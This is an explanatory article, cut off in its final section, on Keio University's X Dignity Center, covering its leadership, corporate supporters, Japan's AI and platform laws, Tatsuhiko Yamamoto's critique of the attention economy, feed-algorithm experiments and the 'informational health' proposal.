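# Keio University's X Dignity Center: AI, human dignity and democracy

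## What is the X Dignity Center, and what rules on AI does Japan already have?

The X Dignity Center is an interdisciplinary research center at Keio University, a private university in Tokyo. It belongs to the Keio University Global Research Institute (KGRI), which runs research across the university's faculties. The center studies what "human" and "human dignity" mean now that AI and neuroscience can predict, and to some extent steer, how people behave. Much of its published work is about who decides what people see online, how that affects their choices and democratic politics, and what news organizations, advertisers, platforms and governments should do about it.

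Keio University's X Dignity Center dates from mid-2024. The official project page, *X Dignity Center* (2026), lists a start-up phase from July 1, 2024 to March 31, 2026 and a present term from April 1, 2026 to March 31, 2029. Keio's earlier page of the same name had the start-up phase ending in June 2026, so the present term began three months ahead of plan. Sources differ slightly on the founding month. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, the constitutional scholar who leads the center, gave June in *The Intersection of Science, Technology, and Humanities in Universities* (2024), which introduced the center to magazine readers that August. Keio University (2024), announcing the inaugural symposium of October 3, gave July, which matches the official start date.

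The "X" stands for crossing. Yamamoto uses it first for boundaries that technology is dissolving, such as those between AI and human, virtual and real, domestic and international, and the humanities and the sciences. The center's founding statement, the *X Dignity Declaration*, adds the boundaries between self and other, people and animals, and male and female. The "X" also stands for the meeting of university, industry and civil society. The founders hope this will create an "academic chain", their phrase for scholarly knowledge passing through society.

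### Three terms

Most of what the center writes about the internet depends on three terms. The *attention economy* is a business model in which services compete for users' limited attention and time and sell them to advertisers. *Profiling* means using personal data to predict a person's traits, tastes and reactions. A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items each user sees, and in what order.

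On a typical social media service, profiling and recommendation form a loop. The service records what a user clicks on and how long she watches, a profiling model estimates what she will react to next, and the recommender system moves that item to the top of her screen. Her reaction provides new data, and the time she spends gives the service another place to show an advertisement. Yamamoto and Nagai (2025), *Transcending the Dilemma of "Growth" and "Dignity"*, is a sponsored dialogue between Yamamoto and an executive of the advertising company Dentsu. In it, Yamamoto observes that most social media are free because users give their attention instead of money. The center calls the whole set of channels through which people publish, find and discuss information the *information space*, and complains that this business model now dominates it.

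### Who runs it

Yamamoto is the center's principal investigator, formally responsible for the project within KGRI, and one of its four co-directors. The others are Junichi Ushiba, a neuroscientist who works on rehabilitation; Takeharu Okubo, a historian of Japanese and East Asian political thought; and Satoko Tokunaga, a scholar of medieval English literature. Below them, the center's *Members* page lists a deputy director, Tatsuya Kurosaka, who specializes in personal data and AI policy, and a steering committee led by Keigo Komamura, a constitutional lawyer who works on free speech. The committee's other members are an anthropologist, a brain scientist from the medical school and a behavioral economist.

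Yamamoto is a professor at Keio's law school who works on constitutional and information law, especially privacy and the protection of personal data. He took his first degree in law at Keio in 1999, finished his doctoral coursework there in 2005 and holds a doctorate in law. He published *The Dilemma of the Attention Economy* in 2024. According to the biography printed with Yamamoto and Nagai in September 2025, he sits on the Consumer Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, and chairs a study group on digital literacy at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That ministry oversees Japan's law on harmful posts and co-wrote the country's AI guidelines for business, so Yamamoto already advises one of the bodies that his center's proposals would most concern.

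Yamamoto founded the center partly out of professional irritation. He recalls that scientists often invited him to join cross-disciplinary projects for "compliance support", such as checking that the research did not break the Personal Information Protection Act, Japan's general data protection law. They almost never asked him to discuss the purpose of the research or the values it served. He grants that even this is progress, since scientists sometimes shunned lawyers as people who would regulate their work when he was a graduate student some twenty years earlier. Still, he thinks the humanities tend to end up as "followers" of the sciences in Japanese joint projects, and he remarks that the cross-disciplinary label helps to win research money. This is one scholar's experience, and he offers no survey of Japanese projects to support it. It does explain why, at the center, scholars of law,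 literature and political thought set the questions and scientists join them as partners.

The membership reflects that design, perhaps too closely. Of the 48 people on Keio University's list for the start-up phase, about twenty give a branch of law as their field. Ushiba and Kenji Tanaka of the medical school are the only two laboratory neuroscientists, though one of the lawyers, Masatoshi Kokubo, also lists computational neuroscience. The center is meant to bring the sciences and the humanities together as equals, but so far it has recruited mostly from the humanities.

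### What it studies

Yamamoto's essay set out five research units, four of them under a co-director. The current project list includes much, but not all, of this plan.

Tokunaga's unit, "Concepts and History", which still exists under that name, was to study the ideas of the human and of dignity through philosophy, literature, art and the history of emotions. One of its projects, the X Dignity Center's *Philosophical and ethical exploration of dignity and human rights*, starts with the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. He held that one must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, and that each person therefore has an absolute worth, which he called dignity. The researchers ask how this moral idea entered law after the Second World War, through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and many national constitutions, and they compare Kant's account with others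 from Socrates to Martha Nussbaum. A second project, *Creative Concepts in Embodied Contexts*, is about what gets lost when people and objects become data. Its example is care, a concept that, on this view, nobody fully grasps without having held a friend's hand or a baby.

Ushiba's unit was called "Brain Mechanisms and Dignity". His work now comes under "Science and the Future" and includes a project on echo chambers, the online settings in which people mostly hear their own opinions repeated. The X Dignity Center's *Empirical Study on the Effects of Echo Chambers* aims to find out why people keep taking part in political feuds and online bullying even when they know the pattern well. The project page lists two members, Ushiba and Kokubo, and does not report any results.

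Yamamoto's own unit, "Norms and Institutions", has grown the most. Its original task was to design a healthy information space and the legal rules for it. The main project, the X Dignity Center's *The Attention Economy and Informational Health*, has 23 members, among them lawyers, economists, a psychologist and employees of Dentsu and the news app company SmartNews. They are developing informational health, the idea that people should be able to choose a varied and traceable diet of information as they do with food. A companion project, *AI-based Scoring of Attention Indicators*, aims to produce a score that shows users how heavily an item relies on attention-grabbing techniques such as loud thumbnail colors. The unit has also expanded well beyond the internet. *Dignity and AI in Employment and Labor* covers software that screens job applicants and rates staff, an area in which the European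 Union's AI law sets strict requirements. *Planetary Health and Human Rights* deals with matters that hardly involve AI, such as migration forced by climate change.

Okubo's planned unit, "Democracy and Human Dignity", was to examine the state and collective decision-making in the age of AI. Recent work on this theme has come through a partnership with the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), a graduate university strong in neuroscience, which the founders had in mind as a partner from the start. Keio University's *OIST-Keio Showcase Talk Series vol.12 "Workshop on the Neural Basis of Democracy"* (2026) describes an online workshop that the two institutions held on June 26, 2026 for neuroscientists, lawyers, social scientists and mathematical physicists. The talks ranged from the history of the public sphere to models of group decisions based on reinforcement learning, a technique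 in which a program learns by trial and reward. Participants also discussed mental privacy and cognitive liberty, two proposed rights that would protect a person's thoughts from being read or altered. In September 2025, the center had taken on two game theorists who study collective decisions.

The fifth unit was to handle joint research with companies. On the current list, people from industry also work in the other projects. For example, the chair and vice-chair of an association for HR technology belong to the project on AI in employment. The center has also added *X Dignity Cultivation* to the original five units. This is a "Foundation Unit" in which the four co-directors try to keep the other projects connected. Such a unit was probably necessary because the founders wanted a loose network, modeled on the private academies and salons of early modern Europe. Yamamoto also planned a "Bridging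 Office", where students would translate humanities research into terms that businesses could use, and an "Engagement Office" for contact with the public.

### Companies and money

The center's advisory board is drawn from business. The X Dignity Center's *Advisory Board* page lists its chairman as Toshikazu Yamaguchi, president of the holding company that owns the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, Japan's largest newspaper. Other members include Jun Sawada, chairman of the telecommunications group NTT, and Seiji Nagai of Dentsu, the executive in the dialogue with Yamamoto. The public broadcaster NHK, the advertising group Hakuhodo DY and LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo! Japan and the messaging app LINE, also have seats. Yamamoto said Yamaguchi and Sawada were chosen for their interest in philosophy as well as their knowledge of industry. Sawada had founded the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy to look for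 new ideas for a digital society.

There is little public information about the X Dignity Center's funding. The center lists eight "corporate supporters": the six organizations on its board, the electronics company NEC and the People Analytics & HR Technology Association. The list gives no amounts and doesn't show whether supporters provide money, staff or something else. Some of them presumably pay, but it is unclear how much of the budget comes from them and how much from Keio or public grants. This matters for the center's independence because several supporters make their money from advertising or news and have a direct interest in its proposals.

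### Japan's rules on AI and online speech

Any rule on AI or online content in Japan must comply with the 1947 Constitution, of which Articles 13 and 21 are the most relevant here. Article 13 requires the state to respect every person as an individual and protects life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness so far as the public welfare allows. Japanese courts and scholars have interpreted it as also protecting privacy and, more tentatively, self-determination. Article 21 guarantees freedom of speech, the press and all other expression, forbids censorship and protects the secrecy of communications.

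Japan's main law on AI is the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. The Act is mainly meant to encourage the development and use of AI. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must draw up a national plan, prepare guidelines in line with international norms, and look into cases where improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights. The government can then offer guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalties for those that do not. It also does not ban any type of AI or create a licensing system. A company whose AI breaks another law, such as one on copyright or personal data, is still liable under that law. The European Union's AI law, by contrast, bans some uses of AI and sets heavy fines for violations.

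The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole Cabinet under the prime minister. The Cabinet adopted the first AI basic plan in December 2025. The plan's stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It calls for wider use in government and industry, more domestic development, and work on making AI trustworthy. It directs ministries but places no legal duties on private firms.

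The AI Guidelines for Business give companies more detailed advice. The communications ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first issued them in April 2024 and have updated them since. They are soft law, so a company can ignore them without breaking any rule. They cover firms that develop AI, provide AI services or use AI in their business. The first of their ten common principles is that AI should be "human-centric". Under this principle, companies should respect human dignity and individual autonomy, avoid AI meant to unfairly manipulate people's decisions or emotions, and take precautions against disinformation. On paper, the Japanese government already accepts much of what the center wants. Yamamoto objects that companies cannot apply a word like "human-centric" well unless they understand it, which takes some acquaintance with the thinkers who, from the Renaissance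 onward, set a human-centered order against a God-centered one.

Japan does have binding rules on how large platforms handle harmful posts. The Information Distribution Platform Act, which revised a 2001 law on internet providers' liability, took effect in April 2025. The communications ministry designates the largest services, which must offer a clear way to request the removal of a post, employ people qualified to assess these requests, and as a rule tell the person who complained their decision within seven days. They must also publish their standards for removing posts and report each year on how they applied them. If a company defies a ministry order to comply, a court can fine it up to 100 million yen. The first companies designated, in April 2025, included Google, Meta, X, TikTok's operator and LY Corporation, which supports the center.

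The Act is legally binding but narrow. The deadline applies to complaints from people who believe that a post violates their rights, for example through defamation or a breach of privacy, and the company decides whether to remove the post. The procedure does not cover a false story that harms nobody in particular. The Act, as it took effect in 2025, also does not regulate how platforms recommend posts, which is the step that interests Yamamoto most. Platforms remain free to decide how their recommender systems rank a post and how many people see it while they handle a complaint.

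## How does the center think AI threatens dignity and democracy?

The center's argument is mostly Yamamoto's. People face far more information than they can take in, and because their attention and free time are limited, attention has a price. In the dialogue with Dentsu and Nagai, Yamamoto says the danger arises when companies add AI to this market, because the loop of profiling and recommendation then becomes a very powerful way to capture attention. Publishers all want the same clicks, so content becomes more sensational, and false stories and defamation spread more easily.

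Yamamoto then treats the recommendation as a stimulus and the click as a reflex, comparing the user to Pavlov's dog, which learned to salivate at a signal. In the founding essay, he credits the American legal scholar Tim Wu with the idea that the internet has become an advertising space resembling an animal experiment, in which companies capture even the time people once spent with friends and family. If clicks are reflexes, users are not really deciding what to read. Yamamoto says an outsider is "hacking" their *self-determination*, or their ability and right to make their own decisions, including which decisions to hand to a machine.

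He argues that this also threatens democracy in two ways. First, democracy is self-determination by a whole society, so people who get used to having their decisions made for them may lose the capacity to govern themselves together. He notes that some people already suggest leaving the political system to AI. Second, personalized feeds enclose people in their own interests and opinions, which makes it hard to form a "public" that shares information and argues about common problems. He thinks the American information space is approaching the "war of all against all" that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described, and he fears that Japan could follow within a few years.

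Yamamoto thinks generative AI, which produces text and images on request, makes both problems worse. In *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science*, an abstract for a talk, he warns of "cognitive offloading", or leaving thinking to machines, and of "ultimate filter bubbles" that offer each user emotional comfort instead of evidence. Modern constitutions separated religion from the state partly to keep conflicts of faith out of public life. He suggests that algorithms may be bringing such conflicts back as a new kind of religious war.

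### Why people should still decide for themselves

Nagai objected that nobody can sort through this flood of information alone, and that an algorithm fitted to the individual may make fewer mistakes at a much lower cost. Yamamoto concedes much of this, including that people cannot, in practice, track every transaction in their data and decide on each one. He still wants to keep self-determination as a principle, for two reasons.

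One is about justification. If people do not decide for themselves, somebody else must decide, by some standard. Yamamoto argues that following an algorithm is ultimately justified only because people chose to entrust the decision to it. Without that choice, they would have no theoretical ground for resisting an algorithm that decided for them in the name of "societal optimization", or on behalf of a "self" that AI had defined. His argument still allows plenty of delegation. He expects "hybrid decision-making", in which people hand part of a judgment to AI, to become important. People can let software choose their news, provided that they have settled which decisions it makes and which they keep. He applies the same rule to a society that uses AI in politics.

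The other reason is privacy. People used to secure it by staying in their own rooms, but now their devices send out data even from there. Yamamoto concludes that people can have privacy only if they decide which data to share and with whom. If they give up that decision, others will define their private sphere, and they will have nowhere left to relax.

The argument about justification works well against imposing algorithms on people, but it is less decisive than Yamamoto suggests. Good results can sometimes justify a decision, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient who has not consented. It also isn't clear what counts as deciding to delegate. Someone who never changes the default settings on her feed has formally handed over a decision, and if the feed has shaped her wishes, her consent may not mean much. Yamamoto needs a test to distinguish real delegation from acquiescence, but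 he doesn't give one in the dialogue. The privacy argument has a similar gap, since a law can protect people by forbidding certain uses of data whether or not they consent.

### The broadcasters' dilemma

Yamamoto agrees with critics who often tell him that the attention economy is nothing new, because commercial television has always given programs away and sold the audience to advertisers. But Japanese broadcasters could never pursue ratings alone, because under the Broadcasting Act they are also expected to serve public purposes, such as the development of democracy. He believes the tension between attracting an audience and serving the public made them more creative. That tension is why he put the word "dilemma" in the title of his book, *アテンション・エコノミーのジレンマ* (*The Dilemma of the Attention Economy*) (Yamamoto, 2024). The book treats the attention economy as a problem for everything from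 personal decisions to democracy, and includes contributions from others on media, law and privacy.

Digital platforms, he says, have no such duty and can focus entirely on capturing attention, with far more data than any broadcaster had. News organizations then have to compete on the platforms' terms. Remarks by two speakers at a roundtable published as Keio University's *The Accelerating Attention Economy and the Future of Social Media* (2025) support this. Chiharu Kinugawa, a reporter at NHK, admitted to caring about page views even though licence fees fund NHK's work. Tsukasa Tanihara, a sociologist at Ritsumeikan University, said that some newspapers now put clickbait headlines on solid articles.

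The contrast with platforms is overstated, though. Sayuri Imako of LY Corporation told the same roundtable that Yahoo! News uses AI to ask people to reconsider unpleasant comments before posting them. The company reports about 24% fewer such comments in the four weeks after the change than in the four weeks before. A platform can evidently take on some public duties without a broadcasting law, although another participant pointed out that companies have little incentive to do so. Yamamoto's claim about creativity is plausible as media history, but he gives no examples of it in the dialogue.

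### The end of the "Order of Man"

In the founding essay, Yamamoto argues that modern law and democracy depend on an "Order of Man", the assumption that human beings are special because they are at least partly rational and can choose freely. This order gradually replaced an "Order of God", as scientists such as Galileo and Newton discredited the old picture of the world and Hobbes and Kant provided a new account of people and the state. Yamamoto thinks that AI and neuroscience are now discrediting the modern picture in turn. He therefore rejects the popular comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution, which changed how people behaved but did not directly interfere with the freedom of their minds. He finds a closer parallel in the sixteenth century, when people began to doubt religious authority.

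He writes that critics have long called free will a fiction, and that the findings of natural science are making it impossible to maintain "even as a fiction".

This is hard to reconcile with his defense of self-determination. A lawyer who doubts free will can usually still treat it as a useful assumption, much as courts presume that an adult who signs a contract meant to agree to it, but Yamamoto's sentence rules that out. If no decision is ever free, a recommender system takes no freedom away, which also undermines his complaint about hacking. That complaint makes sense only if a hacked decision differs from a person's own.

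The sentence probably claims too much. The essay cites no experiment that refutes free will, and successfully predicting people's choices would not refute it. Even if a friend knows for certain that a woman will refuse a bribe, the choice is still hers. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, hold that a choice can be free even if it has physical causes, as long as it comes from the person's own reasons and the person could respond to better ones. On this view, AI threatens self-determination when it bypasses people's reasons, which it can do to varying degrees.

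Yamamoto's later work seems to move in this direction. In his talk on faith and science, he calls for an "Autonomous Individual 2.0", a view of the person that includes vulnerability from the start. The abstract does not explain the idea. If it means that people have a limited and fragile ability to choose, which the law should support, he can defend self-determination without contradiction, but he would have to give up the stronger claim that science has made free choice untenable.

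The *X Dignity Declaration*, which all four co-directors signed, raises a related difficulty. In it, the X Dignity Center warns against the "uncritical assertion that human dignity is a privileged singularity", meaning something that sets humans apart from everything else. The center cites people's growing entanglement with AI and the need to live with other species, and it hopes for the balanced development of "human, non-human, and machinic" life. Yet it also complains that outside forces are replacing "the autonomous will of the individual" and worries about the "sanctity of the self".

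Recognizing dignity in animals need not take any away from people, but the declaration never says what dignity rests on. If it rests on the capacity to make reasoned choices, as it does for Kant, then manipulation clearly attacks it, but most animals don't qualify. If it rests on something people share with animals, such as the ability to suffer, then more beings qualify, but the center needs a further argument to show why a manipulative feed violates it. The center might also one day grant dignity to machines, and it would then have to explain why they should serve people's decisions, as Yamamoto insists AI must.

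### Goldfish and reptiles

The founding essay supports its picture of stimulus and reflex with two scientific claims, and neither holds up. The better-known claim is that the average human attention span has dropped from 12 seconds to 8 since 2000, below a goldfish's 9 seconds. Yamamoto credits this to research by "K. McSpadden". The same three numbers appear in Microsoft Canada's *Attention spans* (2015), a report for marketers, but Microsoft took them from a website called Statistic Brain. Microsoft itself surveyed 2,000 Canadians and made brain recordings from 112, all in late 2014, so its research could not have shown a decline since 2000. In the report's foreword, Microsoft tells readers who believe that digital life is killing attention spans to "think again".

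The eight-second claim can be traced only as far as the website Statistic Brain. A reporter for the BBC's *Busting the attention span myth* contacted the two organizations that the site listed as its sources, and neither could find any record of such research. Gemma Briggs, a psychologist at the Open University, told the BBC that an "average attention span" is a fairly meaningless idea because attention depends on the task. The goldfish figure is also unsound, since scientists use goldfish to study memory because they learn and remember. Yamamoto is not alone, however. King's College London's *Are attention spans really collapsing?* reports that half of the British adults surveyed believed the eight-second claim.

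Better evidence points to a change in habits. Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span*, a reprint of a *Nature* feature from May 2026, describes an analysis of tests that more than 21,000 people in 32 countries took between 1990 and 2021. They had to pick out certain marked letters among similar ones. Children's scores did not change, and adults' scores improved slightly if anything. But the psychologist Gloria Mark, who has tracked office workers for two decades, found that the time they spent on a task on their screens before switching fell from about two and a half minutes in the mid-2000s to about 47 seconds in the early 2020s. Many of these switches are ordinary work, such as opening an e-mail, and people interrupt themselves about as often as something else interrupts them. Still, Mark's findings would support Yamamoto's argument better than the goldfish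 comparison does, because they suggest that the problem comes from surroundings and routines that people could change.

Yamamoto also claims that attention-grabbing technology specifically stimulates the "reptilian brain", by which he means parts such as the brainstem, but he cites no study for this. The term comes from an old theory, which most neuroscientists have abandoned, that the human brain evolved by adding layers on top of a primitive reptile's brain. According to Scientific American, studies have found that the brain activity that predicts how well people sustain attention links the frontal and parietal cortex with deeper structures and the cerebellum. These findings make it unlikely that one ancient part of the brain controls attention, though the studies did not test social media feeds and so don't show what happens in the brain when someone clicks on a thumbnail. Yamamoto could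 drop both claims without weakening his argument much, because it depends only on the point that feeds exploit quick reactions and undermine considered choices.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

There is good evidence for that point, at least on one platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two versions of the Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. One version held the first ten tweets picked for the user by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. The other held the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which version it came from.

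The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings vary), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. In politics, the algorithm therefore held people's attention with material they said they did not want. This is the gap between reaction and choice that Yamamoto describes, although it is much smaller than the gap between a person and Pavlov's dog.

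Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that users would welcome. Even so, the result suggests that giving people more control over their feeds could strengthen individual self-determination without helping to create the shared "public" that Yamamoto wants.

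To find out whether feeds change people, researchers have to alter what users see, not just compare feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. A week later, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Across all groups, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which fits Yamamoto's view that feeds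 influence people without their knowledge. However, the hostile posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts, and moving them down did not significantly reduce the use of X.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, they assigned 9,386 Americans either to the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. These included favoring posts that might bridge political divides and adding reliable news. Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between party supporters by only 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other one. They did not improve well-being or knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell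 a little, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed its own feeds might have more effect. This evidence suggests that platforms can make feeds somewhat healthier without ruining the business of selling attention, which weakens the idea that the business model itself makes feeds divisive.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for democracy. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president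 favorably. Their party loyalties and hostility toward the other party did not change. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable political effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch. The users who started on each feed had chosen it themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

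This study also gives some support to Yamamoto's worry about news organizations. Posts from news outlets appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. The study also shows that his rule on delegation would be hard to apply. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, X's default. Some had presumably chosen it and others had never thought about it.

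### Japan's 2025 upper house election

All four studies concern Americans, who mostly choose between two parties, so the results may not apply to Japan. The closest Japanese evidence from people connected to the center comes from Tanihara, who surveyed voters before and after the July 2025 upper house election and tracked election videos on YouTube. At the roundtable published by Keio University, he described a clean divide around the age of 50. Voters in their sixties and seventies relied on television, newspapers and official election bulletins, and tended to support the Liberal Democratic Party, the Constitutional Democratic Party or Komeito, all long-established parties or their successors. Voters in their forties and younger relied on YouTube and X and leaned toward the Democratic Party for the People or Sanseito, a small party that made large gains. More than 40% of the YouTube videos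 about the election were clips third parties had cut from other material, while the parties' official videos made up 10% to 20%.

Tanihara gave no sample size, but an exit poll by the news agency Jiji Press found a similar pattern. The Japan Times reported that 46.9% of voters used social media or video sites to help them choose a party. Of these, 23.9% voted for Sanseito and 16.5% for the Democratic Party for the People, compared with 11.5% for the Liberal Democrats. These figures do not show that the feeds changed anyone's vote, because younger people use social media more and may have had other reasons to reject the older parties.

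Tanihara also does not regard the divide as a sign of democratic decline. Turnout rose by about six points, and he is glad that younger people who used to get little political information now find it on YouTube. He does not believe that social media makes them vote haphazardly. But Murakami (2025), in *2025年参議院選挙における政党の政治宣伝*, a study of the parties' campaign messages, warns that the jump in turnout was not all good and calls Sanseito's approach "social media populism".

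Tanihara also sees users' own choices as part of the problem. He describes TikTok as the service that most confines users to their own tastes, but he cites reports that YouTube users who just follow the recommendations end up watching more moderate videos. Partisan videos appear on YouTube mainly because users choose them and YouTube learns from the choice. He calls this a kind of "complicity" between algorithms and individuals. The American experiment on X fits that description, since the algorithm introduced people to activists, whom they then chose to follow.

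It is hard to see how people could be complicit if they were acting purely on reflex. Following an account is a choice, even if software suggested it, and Yamamoto's description of delegation allows for such choices. His description of the market and of profiling holds up, as does a milder version of his psychological claim, that feeds often favor what people react to over what they say they want. The link he draws to democracy is much less secure. Feeds can shift some opinions and feelings, usually slightly, but none of these studies tested whether people who let software choose their news become more willing to let others make their political decisions.

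## What is informational health, and could it work?

Informational health is the idea of choosing information as carefully as food. It is the center's main remedy for the attention economy. Yamamoto developed it before the center was founded, with Fujio Toriumi, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo who now also works on the center's project.

Toriumi and Yamamoto (2022) introduced the idea of informational health in January of that year, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their proposal *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech*, subtitled "Digital Diet Declaration", they argued that people were consuming too much information and too narrow a range of it. They provisionally defined informational health as a degree of "immunity" to fake news, meaning critical judgment, which people gain from a balanced variety of information.

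Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues changed the definition in May 2023 in *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0*, a second version with fourteen more authors. In his slides on the release, *「健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0」の公表（5月29日）について*, Yamamoto explained that they wanted a more inclusive one and had the World Health Organization's definition in mind. *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2024), an updated English version, describes informational health as the state of well-being that people want for themselves in their information environment.

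The old and new definitions can conflict. A man who happily reads only about baseball is healthy by his own standard but has little "immunity" by the 2022 standard. The later proposal combines the two by counting some immunity as part of well-being, so it is unclear whether a contented reader can be unhealthy.

The current project continues this work. The X Dignity Center plans to develop recommender systems and platform models based on informational health, and to find partners abroad.

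### Why compare information with food?

*Informational Health* (Toriumi and Yamamoto, 2024) describes today's information space as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. Users get interesting material for free, and a platform that shows them less appealing material risks losing visits. But people sometimes give up a short-term pleasure for a long-term benefit. For example, they eat vegetables they don't much like because they know how diet affects health and can control what they eat. Toriumi and Yamamoto want people to have the same knowledge and control when they consume information.

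Nutrition education took a long time to develop in Japan. Toriumi and colleagues trace it from the military of the Meiji era, which ended in 1912, to a basic law on food education in 2005. They liken today's glut of information to the unbalanced diets that followed Japan's rapid economic growth.

This approach also differs from removing bad posts one at a time. In a presentation to a communications ministry panel, Yamamoto compared that to whack-a-mole, in which new moles keep appearing until somebody improves the soil.

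### Education, labels and check-ups

The 2024 paper proposes three strategies, starting with literacy education. Schools already teach pupils to check who wrote an article and whether other opinions exist. Toriumi and Yamamoto think this is too much to expect of people who don't know how the information space works. They would first teach what the attention economy is and why a feed shows some items and not others, much as Japanese children learn that vegetables provide vitamins and meat provides protein.

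The next strategy is to display "meta-information", or information about where an item came from and how it was made. Readers can already use the CRAAP test, a checklist covering an item's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Toriumi and Yamamoto point out that doing this for every article would be like calculating the vitamins in every meal. They want media companies and platforms to do the work instead, with help from AI. For example, a label could summarize a writer's earlier articles and show that she has close ties to a company she is writing about. Toriumi and colleagues add that labels could show whether a person or an AI made the item. They also want large platforms to publish their mix of political, economic, entertainment and sports news, as Japanese broadcasters must do for their program categories.

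Nobody has yet worked out an equivalent of the calorie for information. Toriumi and Yamamoto acknowledge that it is "not clear" which meta-information affects informational health, or how.

Finally, people could have regular check-ups. Software would examine how varied and credible a person's sources are, and compare what she sees on a social network with what circulates across the whole network. Toriumi and colleagues also suggest a simulation in which users try an extremely one-sided feed, and an avatar that gains weight on sensational stories. A user who disliked her results could reduce the personalization of her feeds or consult a specialist. Toriumi and colleagues call this a "digital diet", unlike a "digital detox", in which people go offline altogether.

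A check-up would need a detailed record of what someone reads, which could also be used to profile them. Toriumi and colleagues call for strong privacy protection but do not explain who would hold the data. Software that analyzed the record on the user's own device would reduce the risk, although it would still need data from platforms to compare the user with others.

Platforms would also need a reason to cooperate. Toriumi and Yamamoto analyzed data from the Japanese news app Gunosy and found that people who read varied articles were more likely to keep using it. The estimated effect was 0.28 in 2019 and 0.17 in 2021, in units the paper does not specify. They matched readers with similar characteristics but did not assign anyone to read varied articles, so the link may exist because curious people both read more widely and stay longer. The result shows that variety and loyalty are compatible,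 but not that adding variety would benefit a platform.

### The attention score

The X Dignity Center plans to use AI to analyze content that receives a lot of attention and identify features such as thumbnail colors and striking words. Each item would then get an attention score based on its use of such techniques, displayed as metadata so that people could consider the score before they click. The project page gives no formula and reports no prototype or results.

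The score would not measure quality, since a tsunami warning should have loud colors and urgent words, and a false story can be written in a calm tone. The developers would also have to separate technique from subject matter, because some stories attract clicks simply by being important. If the score became influential, publishers would probably learn to attract attention in ways it did not measure.

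A recommender system could also use the score to rank items. The following example is an illustration and not the center's formula. Suppose that a user has a 0.10 probability of clicking on item A, which has an attention score of 0.8, and a 0.06 probability of clicking on item B, which has a score of 0.2. The system ranks each item by

click probability × (1 − *w* × attention score),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much the system penalizes attention-grabbing techniques.

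| Weight *w* | Item A | Item B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.060 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.054 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.051 | B |

The order changes when *w* is about 0.59. Whether *w* should be above or below that point is a value judgment about how much popularity is worth giving up for a calmer feed, and data about clicks or colors cannot settle it. Letting each user set *w* would fit Yamamoto's view of self-determination best, but many would still end up with the value the platform chose as the default.

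### Originator Profile

Originator Profile, a Japanese system for verifying who published online content, is much further along. It began in 2021 as a project at Dentsu, which wanted to keep scammers out of online advertising. Dentsu developed the specification with Jun Murai, a Keio professor and internet pioneer, and news publishers joined later. Toriumi and colleagues recommend it for labeling the origin of information.

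Under the scheme, an outside certification body first confirms that a publisher exists and is what it claims to be. The publisher then gets a digitally signed profile that includes its editorial and other policies. When it publishes an article online, it attaches a second signed record that links the article to the profile. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Software in the reader's browser checks the signatures and can detect whether anyone has altered the article since publication. In W3C's *Originator Profile Overview and further discussions* (2025), a meeting record from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, the developers stress that a publisher cannot simply vouch for its own existence.

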